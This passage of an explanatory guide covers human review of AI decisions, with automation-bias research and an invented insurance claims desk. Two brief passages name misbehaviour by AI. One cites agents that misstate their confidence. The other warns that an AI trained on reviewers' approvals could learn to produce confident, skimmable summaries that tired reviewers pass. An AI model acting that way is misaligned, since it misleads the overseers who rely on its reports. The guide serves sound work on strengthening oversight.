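Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements were true, after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. The participants were less accurate than the AI when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and more accurate in between. When the AI's estimate was 50%, which is no better than guessing, participants were right 62% of the time. In September 2024, the researchers used these results to set thresholds and compared several arrangements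 with new participants.

| Who decided | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between the AI and people worked better than giving them all to either one. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases made no significant further difference, as one might expect when that probability carries little information about the answer. The participants were members of the public, so professional fact-checkers might have improved the results more.

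The August 2026 version of the paper estimates the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent OpenAI model. With web search, Sol judged 86.4% of statements correctly. The best division would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, and its advantage over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people made every decision with Sol's advice, accuracy would drop to 83.0%. Agarwal and colleagues predicted these figures from how people had responded to GPT-4o, without running a new trial. They also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset, so Sol is probably more accurate than its score suggests.

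On tasks where people and software can look up the same public information, human review is likely to add less accuracy as models improve. A claims handler may have a more lasting advantage, because they can phone a customer or ask a builder whether a repair estimate makes sense.

A threshold is based only on how confident the AI is, even though people may find the same cases hard. Learned deferral is meant to account for this by training a model on past cases with known outcomes to predict whether the AI or a person is more likely to be right. If the AI is right on 70% of a certain kind of injury claim and handlers are right on 90%, the model sends those claims to handlers. If both are right on 70%, the company can automate those claims and save the cost of human review.

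The training data must include human decisions on the kinds of claims the company may later automate, and those decisions stop accumulating once it does. Agarwal and colleagues argue that existing methods of dividing cases also ignore how people respond to the division. For example, handlers who know they receive only suspicious claims may start rejecting good ones, which would raise the false override rate above the one estimated from old records.

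Both methods can fail when the AI is confidently wrong. Suppose an insurer extends its home policy to cover flooding from blocked drains, but its AI still refuses such claims with 99% confidence. A threshold below 99% would not send them to a person. Learned deferral would miss them too if it was trained only on cases from before the change.

Such failures are a particular concern with language models. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on these models frequently misstate their confidence. It adds that errors show up quickly in software, where a program can test the output, but a qualified person has to assess legal work. Deciding whether a policy covers a claim is more like legal work.

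How a company obtains the probability also matters. In the fact-checking study, GPT-4o's accuracy was 73.3% when the researchers calculated the probability from the likelihood of the model answering "true" or "false", but 67.5% when they asked the model to state a probability. The first method is not easily available for reasoning models such as Sol, and the probabilities these models state often appear to be rounded.

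A company can partly correct the scores by calibrating them. It groups past cases by the AI's score and replaces each score with the share of cases in that group that the AI got right. If the AI was right on only 85% of the claims it scored at 95%, the company treats 95% as 85%. This makes the scores accurate on average for similar cases, but it cannot identify which claims the AI got wrong, and it may stop working when new claims differ from past ones.

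Even well-calibrated confidence scores are not enough to decide whether to follow the person or the AI, however high the confidence. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that no general rule for combining their predictions can be reliable in every setting unless it effectively always follows the same one. A rule that uses more knowledge of a particular task could still be reliable, so a threshold that works for windscreen claims needs to be tested again before the company uses it for injury claims.

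The practical safeguard is to check a random sample of the cases that the rule automates, including those where the AI is most confident. If the claims desk reviewed 200 of its 8,000 lower-risk claims each month, the sample would contain about three errors and reviewers would catch about two. By the formula, this review would lose $688 a month. But if a change in the policy raised the error rate in that group to 6%, the sample would contain about 12 errors and reviewers would catch about seven, which would give someone a reason to investigate.

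### What the formula leaves out

The law requires a person to be involved in some decisions, regardless of the formula's result. People may also deserve a hearing even when hearings would not make decisions more accurate on average. Someone whose insurance claim for a burnt-out house is rejected has an interest in explaining their circumstances to a person who can act on them, and that interest is not counted in the formula.

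L should include the customer's losses as well as the company's. If an insurer wrongly refuses a $500 claim, the customer loses $500 and the insurer may save it. An insurer that counted only its own losses could therefore conclude that wrong refusals are not worth catching. Similarly, M should include the harm when a reviewer wrongly refuses a claim that the AI would have paid.

Appeals reduce the loss from some errors, but they are a biased measure of the AI's error rate because few customers complain about being overpaid. A fall in appeals could mean that the AI has improved or that the appeals form has become harder to find.

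Averages are a poor guide to rare, very large losses. A one-in-ten-million chance of losing $50 million adds only $5 to the expected cost of a claim, yet such a loss could bankrupt a small insurer. No company could estimate that chance from 10,000 claims a month. The formula also treats each claim separately, while a single software fault could send thousands of payments to the wrong accounts in an afternoon. Limits on the system's total hourly payouts would protect against this better than a reviewer checking one claim at a time.

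Reviews also produce information and keep people in practice. This is especially valuable when a system is new and nobody knows p for the company's own cases. An insurer could have people check every claim for the first month, even if some of those reviews lose money, and use the results to decide which types to automate. It would need to repeat some of these checks whenever the vendor updates the model, because the new version may make mistakes on different claims.

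## Why reviewers miss AI errors

Research on how people overlook a machine's errors began in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without it monitored the instruments better. Those who had it missed events it did not flag and followed recommendations that contradicted both their training and correctly working instruments.

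Reviewers make an error of commission when they follow the AI's wrong advice. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the AI did not flag, and in that case the screen shows nothing for them to disagree with. A claims handler makes an error of commission by approving the AI's refusal of a claim when the policy in the file covers the damage, and an error of omission by overlooking an unflagged forged invoice.

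Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments from aviation, medicine and the military in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They traced both complacency and automation bias to limited attention, which people shift away from a task that a reliable machine seems to be handling. Both experts and novices made these errors, and training did not easily correct them. In one experiment, pilots received a false alert telling them to shut down an engine. Every pilot shut it down, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. In another experiment, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed, considerably fewer controllers spotted a conflict than when they worked without it.

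### How a wrong answer gets past the reviewer

A reviewer at an approval gate usually sees the AI's answer before forming one of their own. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If the AI's answer is that a pipe burst because of poor maintenance, the reviewer may search the photographs for signs of poor maintenance and pay less attention to evidence of frost.

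Advice can also change a judgement that someone has already made. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images and could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the side the AI's was on. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports a 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560), but the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though it appeared to make them more severe.

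Disagreeing with the AI can take more work than agreeing. In an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Some participants only had to mark the wrong figures, while others also had to enter the correct ones. Those who had to enter corrections missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower.

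The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to object but did not make them worse at the task overall. Whether that hurts a company depends on how common errors are. At the invented claims desk, where 4% of recommendations are wrong, a drop of one percentage point in the detection rate costs $0.20 per claim, while the same drop in the false override rate saves $1.92.

Beck and colleagues also found that detection rates varied widely by type of error. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise. In one table, the AI's figure was correct but only someone who knew the rules could tell, and just 21% of participants accepted it. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a lack of knowledge.

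Past accuracy gives people a reason to check less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

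| AI's accuracy | Average time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| 100% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters clearly spent less time with the 85% accurate AI than with the 75% accurate one. The evidence that they also made worse decisions is weak. The gap of one percentage point in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and it approached statistical significance only when Dell'Acqua weighted each decision by the recruiter's confidence (p = 0.05 to 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He also notes that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have scored 85% by simply following it.

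It is less clear how quickly people form an impression of a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research showing that early interactions strongly shape later behaviour. But when Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three figures all right or all wrong, they found no measurable effect on how participants handled the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change what people already believe about AI. Some participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and those who viewed it more favourably missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which gave suspicious participants an advantage. In a job where the AI is right 96% of the time, the same suspicion could lower accuracy.

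Language model errors are also hard to spot because a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people treated fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says it is plausible that confident wording increases automation bias, but the studies it covers did not test this directly.

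Citations may make reviewers more likely to accept AI errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they used a language model. When a physician was wrong alone and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time, or 77% if they judged that a source it cited supported the answer. But when the physician was right alone and the model was wrong, the share who kept their own answer fell from 92% to 35% if they judged that a cited source supported the model's answer. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so those already inclined to accept an answer may have been more likely to judge that its sources supported it.

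A reviewer may also feel that part of the responsibility lies elsewhere. People often make less effort when they share a task, and Parasuraman and Manzey argued that this also happens when they share it with a machine. In one flight study, adding a second crew member made no difference to automation bias, but Skitka and her colleagues found that holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced the bias. These studies were not done in offices, where a handler may assume that the vendor has tested the system and the vendor may assume that handlers will catch its mistakes.

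### Why reviewers miss rare errors more often

Dell'Acqua explains the effect of a better AI with a simple model. A correct decision gives the recruiter a payoff of 1, and a careful check reduces the payoff by C, which is less than one half. After seeing the AI's score, the recruiter estimates the probability that the candidate is good. If that probability is below C or above 1 − C, the recruiter does better by following the AI than by checking. If C is 0.05, for example, the recruiter checks only candidates whose probability of being good is between 5% and 95%.

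As the AI becomes more precise, more of its scores fall outside this range, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates. In the model, a check always produces the right answer, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification. Decisions are therefore perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter checks every candidate, and when it is flawless, because no check is needed, but they are worse in between. In a real company, the reviewer does the checking while the company or the customer bears most of the loss from a missed error, so the reviewer may stop checking at an error rate where the company would still want them to continue.

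When the evidence is ambiguous, even a reviewer who examines every case will miss a larger share of errors if errors are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the invoice lacks a tax number in 80% of the claims the AI gets wrong and in 10% of those it gets right. The table shows how likely the AI is to be wrong about a claim when the invoice lacks a tax number.

| Share of all recommendations that are wrong | Chance that the AI is wrong on a claim with this sign |
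|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 4% | 25% |
| 1% | 7% |

If half of all recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who wanted to be right as often as possible would reject the recommendation on these claims and catch 80% of the errors. At the desk's error rate of 4%, the same reviewer would approve them all and catch none, because the AI is right on three out of four of these claims. Approving also costs the desk slightly less, an average of $125 per claim (25% of $500) compared with $150 for rejecting (75% of $200). The reviewer could phone the supplier instead, but would find nothing wrong on three out of four calls.

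Many experiments contain far more errors than a working system would. At the hypothetical claims desk, a reviewer who spends six minutes on each claim meets an error about once every two and a half hours. Detection rates from an experiment in which half the answers are wrong may therefore overstate the share of errors that this reviewer would catch. The effect of rare errors is distinct from approval fatigue, which develops over a long run of requests.

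Reviewers also get little feedback on what they miss, because an undetected error looks the same to them as a correct output. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they checked less once a tool had worked well for a while, and several did not notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong. The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed a defect when an automatic test failed, but when the tests passed despite a defect, they often missed it and remained highly confident, having made only generic checks or misread the evidence.

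Parasuraman and Manzey reported that complacency fell sharply when a machine's reliability varied over time instead of staying constant. Companies normally want their AI to be both accurate and consistent, but that consistency may make reviewers more complacent.

### How much protection expertise gives

To compare an AI's answer with an independent one, an expert has to do the work that the AI appears to have made unnecessary. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

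| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread more than half of the mammograms shown with wrong suggestions. The researchers supplied the suggestions rather than using a real system, so these figures do not predict how radiologists would respond to a product they use every day.

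Training in AI also offers limited protection. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

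Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations and scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. The other half, for whom the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations, scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because the average includes three cases with sound advice, the effect on the flawed cases was probably larger.

However, the trial had no group working without AI. The physicians who received flawed advice also missed three correct recommendations that the others received, which may explain part of the gap. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy significantly below it, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists accept wrong output more often, and that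 people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

Automation bias can be much smaller when experts do work resembling their normal job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker where specialists performed realistic tasks. Several of the nine had used online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend.

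How often reviewers accept AI errors varies, as two medical examples show. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those, pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. That is 10% of the AI's errors but 0.2% of all observations. A vendor could truthfully quote the lower figure, but the higher one is closer to what a company needs to know about its reviewers.

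### When reviewers reject good advice

People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the United States Military Academy and the general public on an identification task in which they could change their answers after seeing an AI's. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. The study did not test whether participants overlooked problems the AI failed to flag.

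In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 and found that it did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 alone outperformed them. GPT-4 alone also scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which physicians did improve with AI but still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

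Dell'Acqua's recruiters showed the same reluctance in a simpler setting. Some had an AI that was always right and were told it was right in more than 99% of cases, yet they followed it only about 85% of the time. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed humans overall. One memorable AI mistake at a claims desk could therefore increase false overrides for some time.

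The European Commission's experiment with fair and biased AI systems does not clearly show either too much trust in AI or too little. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the hiring and lending professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's policy research group, first summarised the result as overseers having "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) later emphasised that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one. Both descriptions are consistent with the 55% rate.

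People do not always learn from experience when to reject an AI's advice. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found in an experiment that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. By contrast, they mention British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice.

### Telling justified reliance from bias

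Following a system that is usually right can be rational, even when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI is right on 96% of simple claims and a handler working alone is right on 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated and exactly one of them is right about a claim, the chance that it is the AI is:

**(0.96 × 0.10) ÷ (0.96 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.90) = 73%**

A handler who has no further evidence should therefore follow the AI when they disagree, even though the AI will be wrong in 27% of those cases. An investigator who saw only those errors would find handlers repeatedly giving up correct judgements for wrong advice. But if the AI were right on 70% of a certain type of injury claim and the handler on 90%, the AI would be right in only 21% of disagreements, and routinely following it would be a mistake.

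Reliance on AI is justified to the extent that people follow right advice more often than wrong advice, and their overall agreement rate cannot show this. For example, two reviewers could each check 1,000 recommendations, 40 of them wrong, and each approve 960, but differ in how many of the wrong ones they approve.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 960 | 960 |
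| Wrong recommendations rejected | 36 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 4 of 960 | 38 of 960 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 8 | 76 |

Reviewer A and Reviewer B both approve 96% of the AI's recommendations, but Reviewer A corrects most of the AI's errors, while Reviewer B leaves almost twice as many wrong decisions as the AI would have made alone.

These figures show that Reviewer B is ineffective, but not why. If B also gets the 38 missed claims wrong when working without the AI, the likely cause is a lack of knowledge or information. If B gets them right alone but wrong after seeing the AI's recommendation, the cause is automation bias.

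## Designing a review that catches errors

Reviewers who would get a claim wrong even without the AI need more knowledge or more information in the file. Those who would get it right alone but accept the AI's mistake may need a different screen or procedure. A process owner can change who reviews, what they see and when, what they must do before deciding, and how the company pays and judges them.

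### Who reviews

The reviewer should be able to decide the case unaided and have the authority to change the outcome. General seniority does not guarantee that ability. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts also over-rely on AI, especially when working slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an AI agent to write in an unfamiliar language. A handler with twenty years in motor insurance may likewise over-rely on AI when reviewing a subsidence claim. Sending each claim to a specialist costs more, and claims wait when the specialist is away.

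Reviewers also need to know who can answer questions about the AI's work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners about how they review code changes written by people and by AI. Of these, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review when AI had written the change, compared with 14.6% when a person had. Their answers may not match what they do at work. An insurer could still name someone who knows, for example, which version of the policy wording the AI uses.

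Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval review it. A handler with a target for closed claims benefits, because approving the AI's recommendation is the quickest way to close one. The insurer could have another team review large refusals, although that team would have to read each file from the beginning. Using a separate team also achieves little if both teams report to a manager with the same target.

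### What the reviewer sees

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, even when it was wrong. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. For example, an explanation such as "damage consistent with gradual wear" leaves a claims handler with all the checking still to do, but a link to the relevant line in the plumber's report makes the check quick.

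*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten forms of AI help for people judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. It focused on 280 sentences on which an AI checker had low confidence. People working alone were right 71.3% of the time on these sentences, and the AI 60.5%. When people saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and selected quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when people judged the uncertain sentences with this evidence and the AI judged the rest, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

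As participants improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer began to reduce their accuracy. The participants were online workers with no particular skill in fact-checking. Experienced claims handlers may have more in common with the practised participants, so a screen that helps an insurer's new staff may not help its experienced staff.

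A study of court files is closer to claims work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built to help a Los Angeles court review debt cases in which the person sued has usually not responded. The files average about 55 pages, and court attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The tool checks seven legal requirements separately and highlights, in the original document, the quotation or table each recommendation is based on. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those using the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster, averaged across the requirements, than those without it. The gains were largest where the reviewer had to search many documents.

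The comparison group had no AI, so the study cannot separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations. Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students reading legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

A citation can quote a document accurately but omit the next sentence, which contradicts the quotation. The reviewer therefore needs easy access to the whole document. A buyer can also ask the vendor whether the AI selects quotations before writing its recommendation or afterwards. According to research that Worledge and colleagues cite, selecting them first leads to fewer unsupported claims.

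Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools distinguish AI statements from information a person has validated. If a claims screen displays "cover confirmed", it should show whether a handler or the AI confirmed it. The screen should also show the consequences of the decision and whether the company could reverse it. In interviews with Dissanayake and colleagues, regular AI users said they checked more closely when the stakes were high, which they can do only if they know the stakes. The interviews do not establish that displaying this information would help reviewers catch more errors.

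### When the reviewer sees the AI's answer

Reviewers who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer cannot use that answer as their starting point. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual experimental procedure, in which participants make a prediction and rate their confidence, read the AI's prediction and explanation, and then give a final prediction and confidence rating. Comparing the two predictions also shows whether seeing the AI's answer led the person to correct a mistake or to make one.

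Recording a judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online participants. They looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking to ask for it.

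| Result | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Identified the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced automation bias, but when the AI was wrong, people who used it still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that recording a judgement works better than a delay.

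Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the forcing steps also led people to reject some correct suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was correct, participants identified the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its answer at once, and about 67% of the time with a forcing step. The difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the same steps would lower overall accuracy by about four percentage points with an AI that is right 96% of the time.

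The invented claims desk has the same problem. A forcing step that raised the detection rate by ten percentage points would save $2.00 per claim, but a one-point rise in false overrides would cost $1.92. On the riskiest fifth of claims, where the AI is wrong 14% of the time, the same changes would save $7.00 and cost $1.72, so it makes sense to use forcing steps mainly on those claims. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using them only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially.

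Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions work in which such steps may have worsened automation bias. Training people to use forcing strategies on their own is no more dependable. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which training in cognitive errors and how to counter them improved mental health professionals' diagnoses, and another in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

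Individual differences may explain some of this. In the psychiatric study, the steps failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found a less clear division. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy effortful thinking (from 8% to 29%) and those who do not (from 9% to 26%) made similar gains in identifying the ingredient. Only those who enjoy it became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

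### What the reviewer has to do

A review screen can prompt reviewers to give a reason, check a named fact or choose between options. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions that make people reason about an AI's work. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

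People who looked for assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than those who considered a changed step, but they did not differ significantly from people who answered no questions. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, their feedback was less accurate than that of people who answered no questions. Answering both kinds of question had no clear benefit either. The experiment therefore offers little support for adding a general question such as "What assumptions does this recommendation make?" to every claim.

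The wording of review instructions should at least match the mistake they are meant to catch. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* suggests that a delay or several initial hypotheses may help people who stay too close to their first impression. People who look only for supporting evidence may need to search for evidence against their view. For example, a handler who has already decided that a claim is fraudulent could look for a fact that is more likely to appear in the file of an honest claim than a fraudulent one.

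A named fact, like each legal requirement in the Los Angeles tool, gives the reviewer a smaller and clearer thing to check. The fact should come from the file rather than from the AI's explanation. In the experiment in *More Isn't Always Better*, participants had to select the features that the AI had highlighted. This showed that they had read the AI's explanation, but a similar check would not show that a handler had read the claim. Checking a named fact can, however, narrow the reviewer's attention so much that they overlook a problem elsewhere.

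Reviewers who are given two possible answers don't have to simply accept or reject one, but they may still favour the first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw two AI answers to questions on which the AI had low confidence. For some difficult questions, the second answer was often correct, and the researchers suggest that people may have discounted it. A company that offers options should vary their order.

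Users often dislike the designs that protect them from AI errors. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants handled the AI's mistakes best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The average preference rating was slightly lower with forcing steps (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), but the difference was not significant. However, participants who enjoy effortful thinking, who gained most from the steps, liked them significantly less. Ghosh and colleagues' participants found the question about a changed step more helpful, although people who answered it missed more errors. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor way to choose a review screen.

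Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if a vendor trains its AI on reviewers' approvals, the AI could produce more summaries that are confident and easy to skim, because tired reviewers may approve them.

### How the company pays and judges reviewers

A bonus based on the number of claims closed rewards reviewers for skipping the steps described above. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and rewarding careful oversight instead. Each reviewer then closes fewer claims, and the company needs another way to tell who is doing the job well.

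Override rates and review times are easy to game as measures of review quality. If managers reward overrides, reviewers may reject correct recommendations. If managers reward longer reviews, reviewers can leave a file open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues call this Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score on it. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company may later use the data to evaluate performance.

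A fairer way to judge reviewers is by how often they decide correctly on cases with known answers, including cases where the AI was right. The company should also protect reviewers who reject a recommendation for a sound reason and turn out to be wrong. Otherwise, they learn that following the AI is safer for them.

### The Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi inventory as a checklist

Mitchell and colleagues collected these and other measures in an inventory but ran no experiments, so a measure's inclusion does not mean that it works. In the table, "tested" means that experiments have compared people's decisions with and without the measure or something close to it. "Partly tested" means that the evidence covers only part of the measure or comes from a different kind of work. "Proposal" means that the measure is supported mainly by argument.

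| Measure | Status | Evidence or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the AI's | Tested | Mixed results |
| Choose whether and when to see the AI's output | Tested | Less automation bias in the meal experiment, but no overall gain |
| Answer a question about the reasoning | Tested | No clear gain over asking nothing |
| Verify explicitly before a consequential action | Proposal | Reviewers may treat it as another click |
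| Limit what the AI may do without approval | Proposal | Depends on choosing the right limits |
| Review related actions as a batch | Proposal | One bad action may be harder to notice |
| Automate checks that need no judgement | Partly tested | People notice failed checks, but passed checks can falsely reassure them |
| Direct attention to what matters on the screen | Tested | Showing evidence helped at first, then stopped helping |
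| Track review times and override rates | Proposal | Can reveal a problem but does not fix it |
| Track requests for more evidence | New proposal | Mitchell and colleagues' own idea |
| Track whether the AI's style changes as reviewers tire | New proposal | Mitchell and colleagues' own idea |
| Use seeded errors and audit past decisions | Measurement | Someone must act on the results |
| Have another AI watch for failing oversight | Proposal | That AI also needs testing |
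| Train people to evaluate AI output and monitor their own attention | Partly tested | Mixed results from related training in medicine |
| Have people regularly work without AI | Proposal | Maintains skill rather than improving a single review |
| Use breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Partly tested | Research on people monitoring automated systems |
| Assign reviewers with expertise | Partly tested | Experts resist wrong advice more often, but still follow much of it |
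| Separate reviewers from those who benefit from approval | Proposal | Shared targets can undo it |
| Reward careful review instead of volume | Partly tested | Accountability for accuracy reduced automation bias in flight simulations |

Mitchell and colleagues advise combining several measures. They note that some, such as role separation and audits, do not depend on the reviewer's judgement at the moment of decision. That is a good reason to put those measures in place first. Adding every forcing step to the same screen would be harder to justify, given the results for combined questions.

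### Rewriting a claims screen

Suppose the desk in this example receives a $3,000 claim for water damage from a burst pipe. The policy covers damage caused by frost but not by poor maintenance. The current screen shows "AI recommends: deny", a confidence of 94% and the reason "poor maintenance". The handler can accept the recommendation with one click, without opening the file, but has to fill in a form to disagree.

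A redesigned review could work like this:

1. The screen shows the amount claimed and the consequences of a refusal. The customer has no working kitchen, and a later payment would not undo the weeks without one.
2. The handler sees the relevant policy clause beside the plumber's report, the photographs and the weather record. The AI's recommendation stays hidden.
3. The screen asks what caused the pipe to burst. The handler chooses frost, poor maintenance, another cause or "the file does not show", and marks the passage or photograph that supports the finding.
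4. The handler notes anything else that looks wrong and records a provisional decision to pay, refuse or ask for more information.
5. The screen reveals the AI's recommendation and the passages it relied on. The handler makes the final decision and gives a one-line reason, whether they agree with the AI or not.

In this case, the AI relied on a mention of corrosion on the first page of the plumber's report. According to the second page, the pipe split along its length after freezing, and the weather record shows a night at −9°C. A handler who has marked those lines can cite them against the recommendation. If the handler also stopped at the first page, the AI's answer would reinforce the mistake.

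Another weakness is that the software can check that the handler marked a passage, but can't easily check that it supports the finding. A handler who concentrates on the cause of the leak may also overlook a forged invoice, so the fourth step includes a question about other problems. The company could add a second question that varies from claim to claim.

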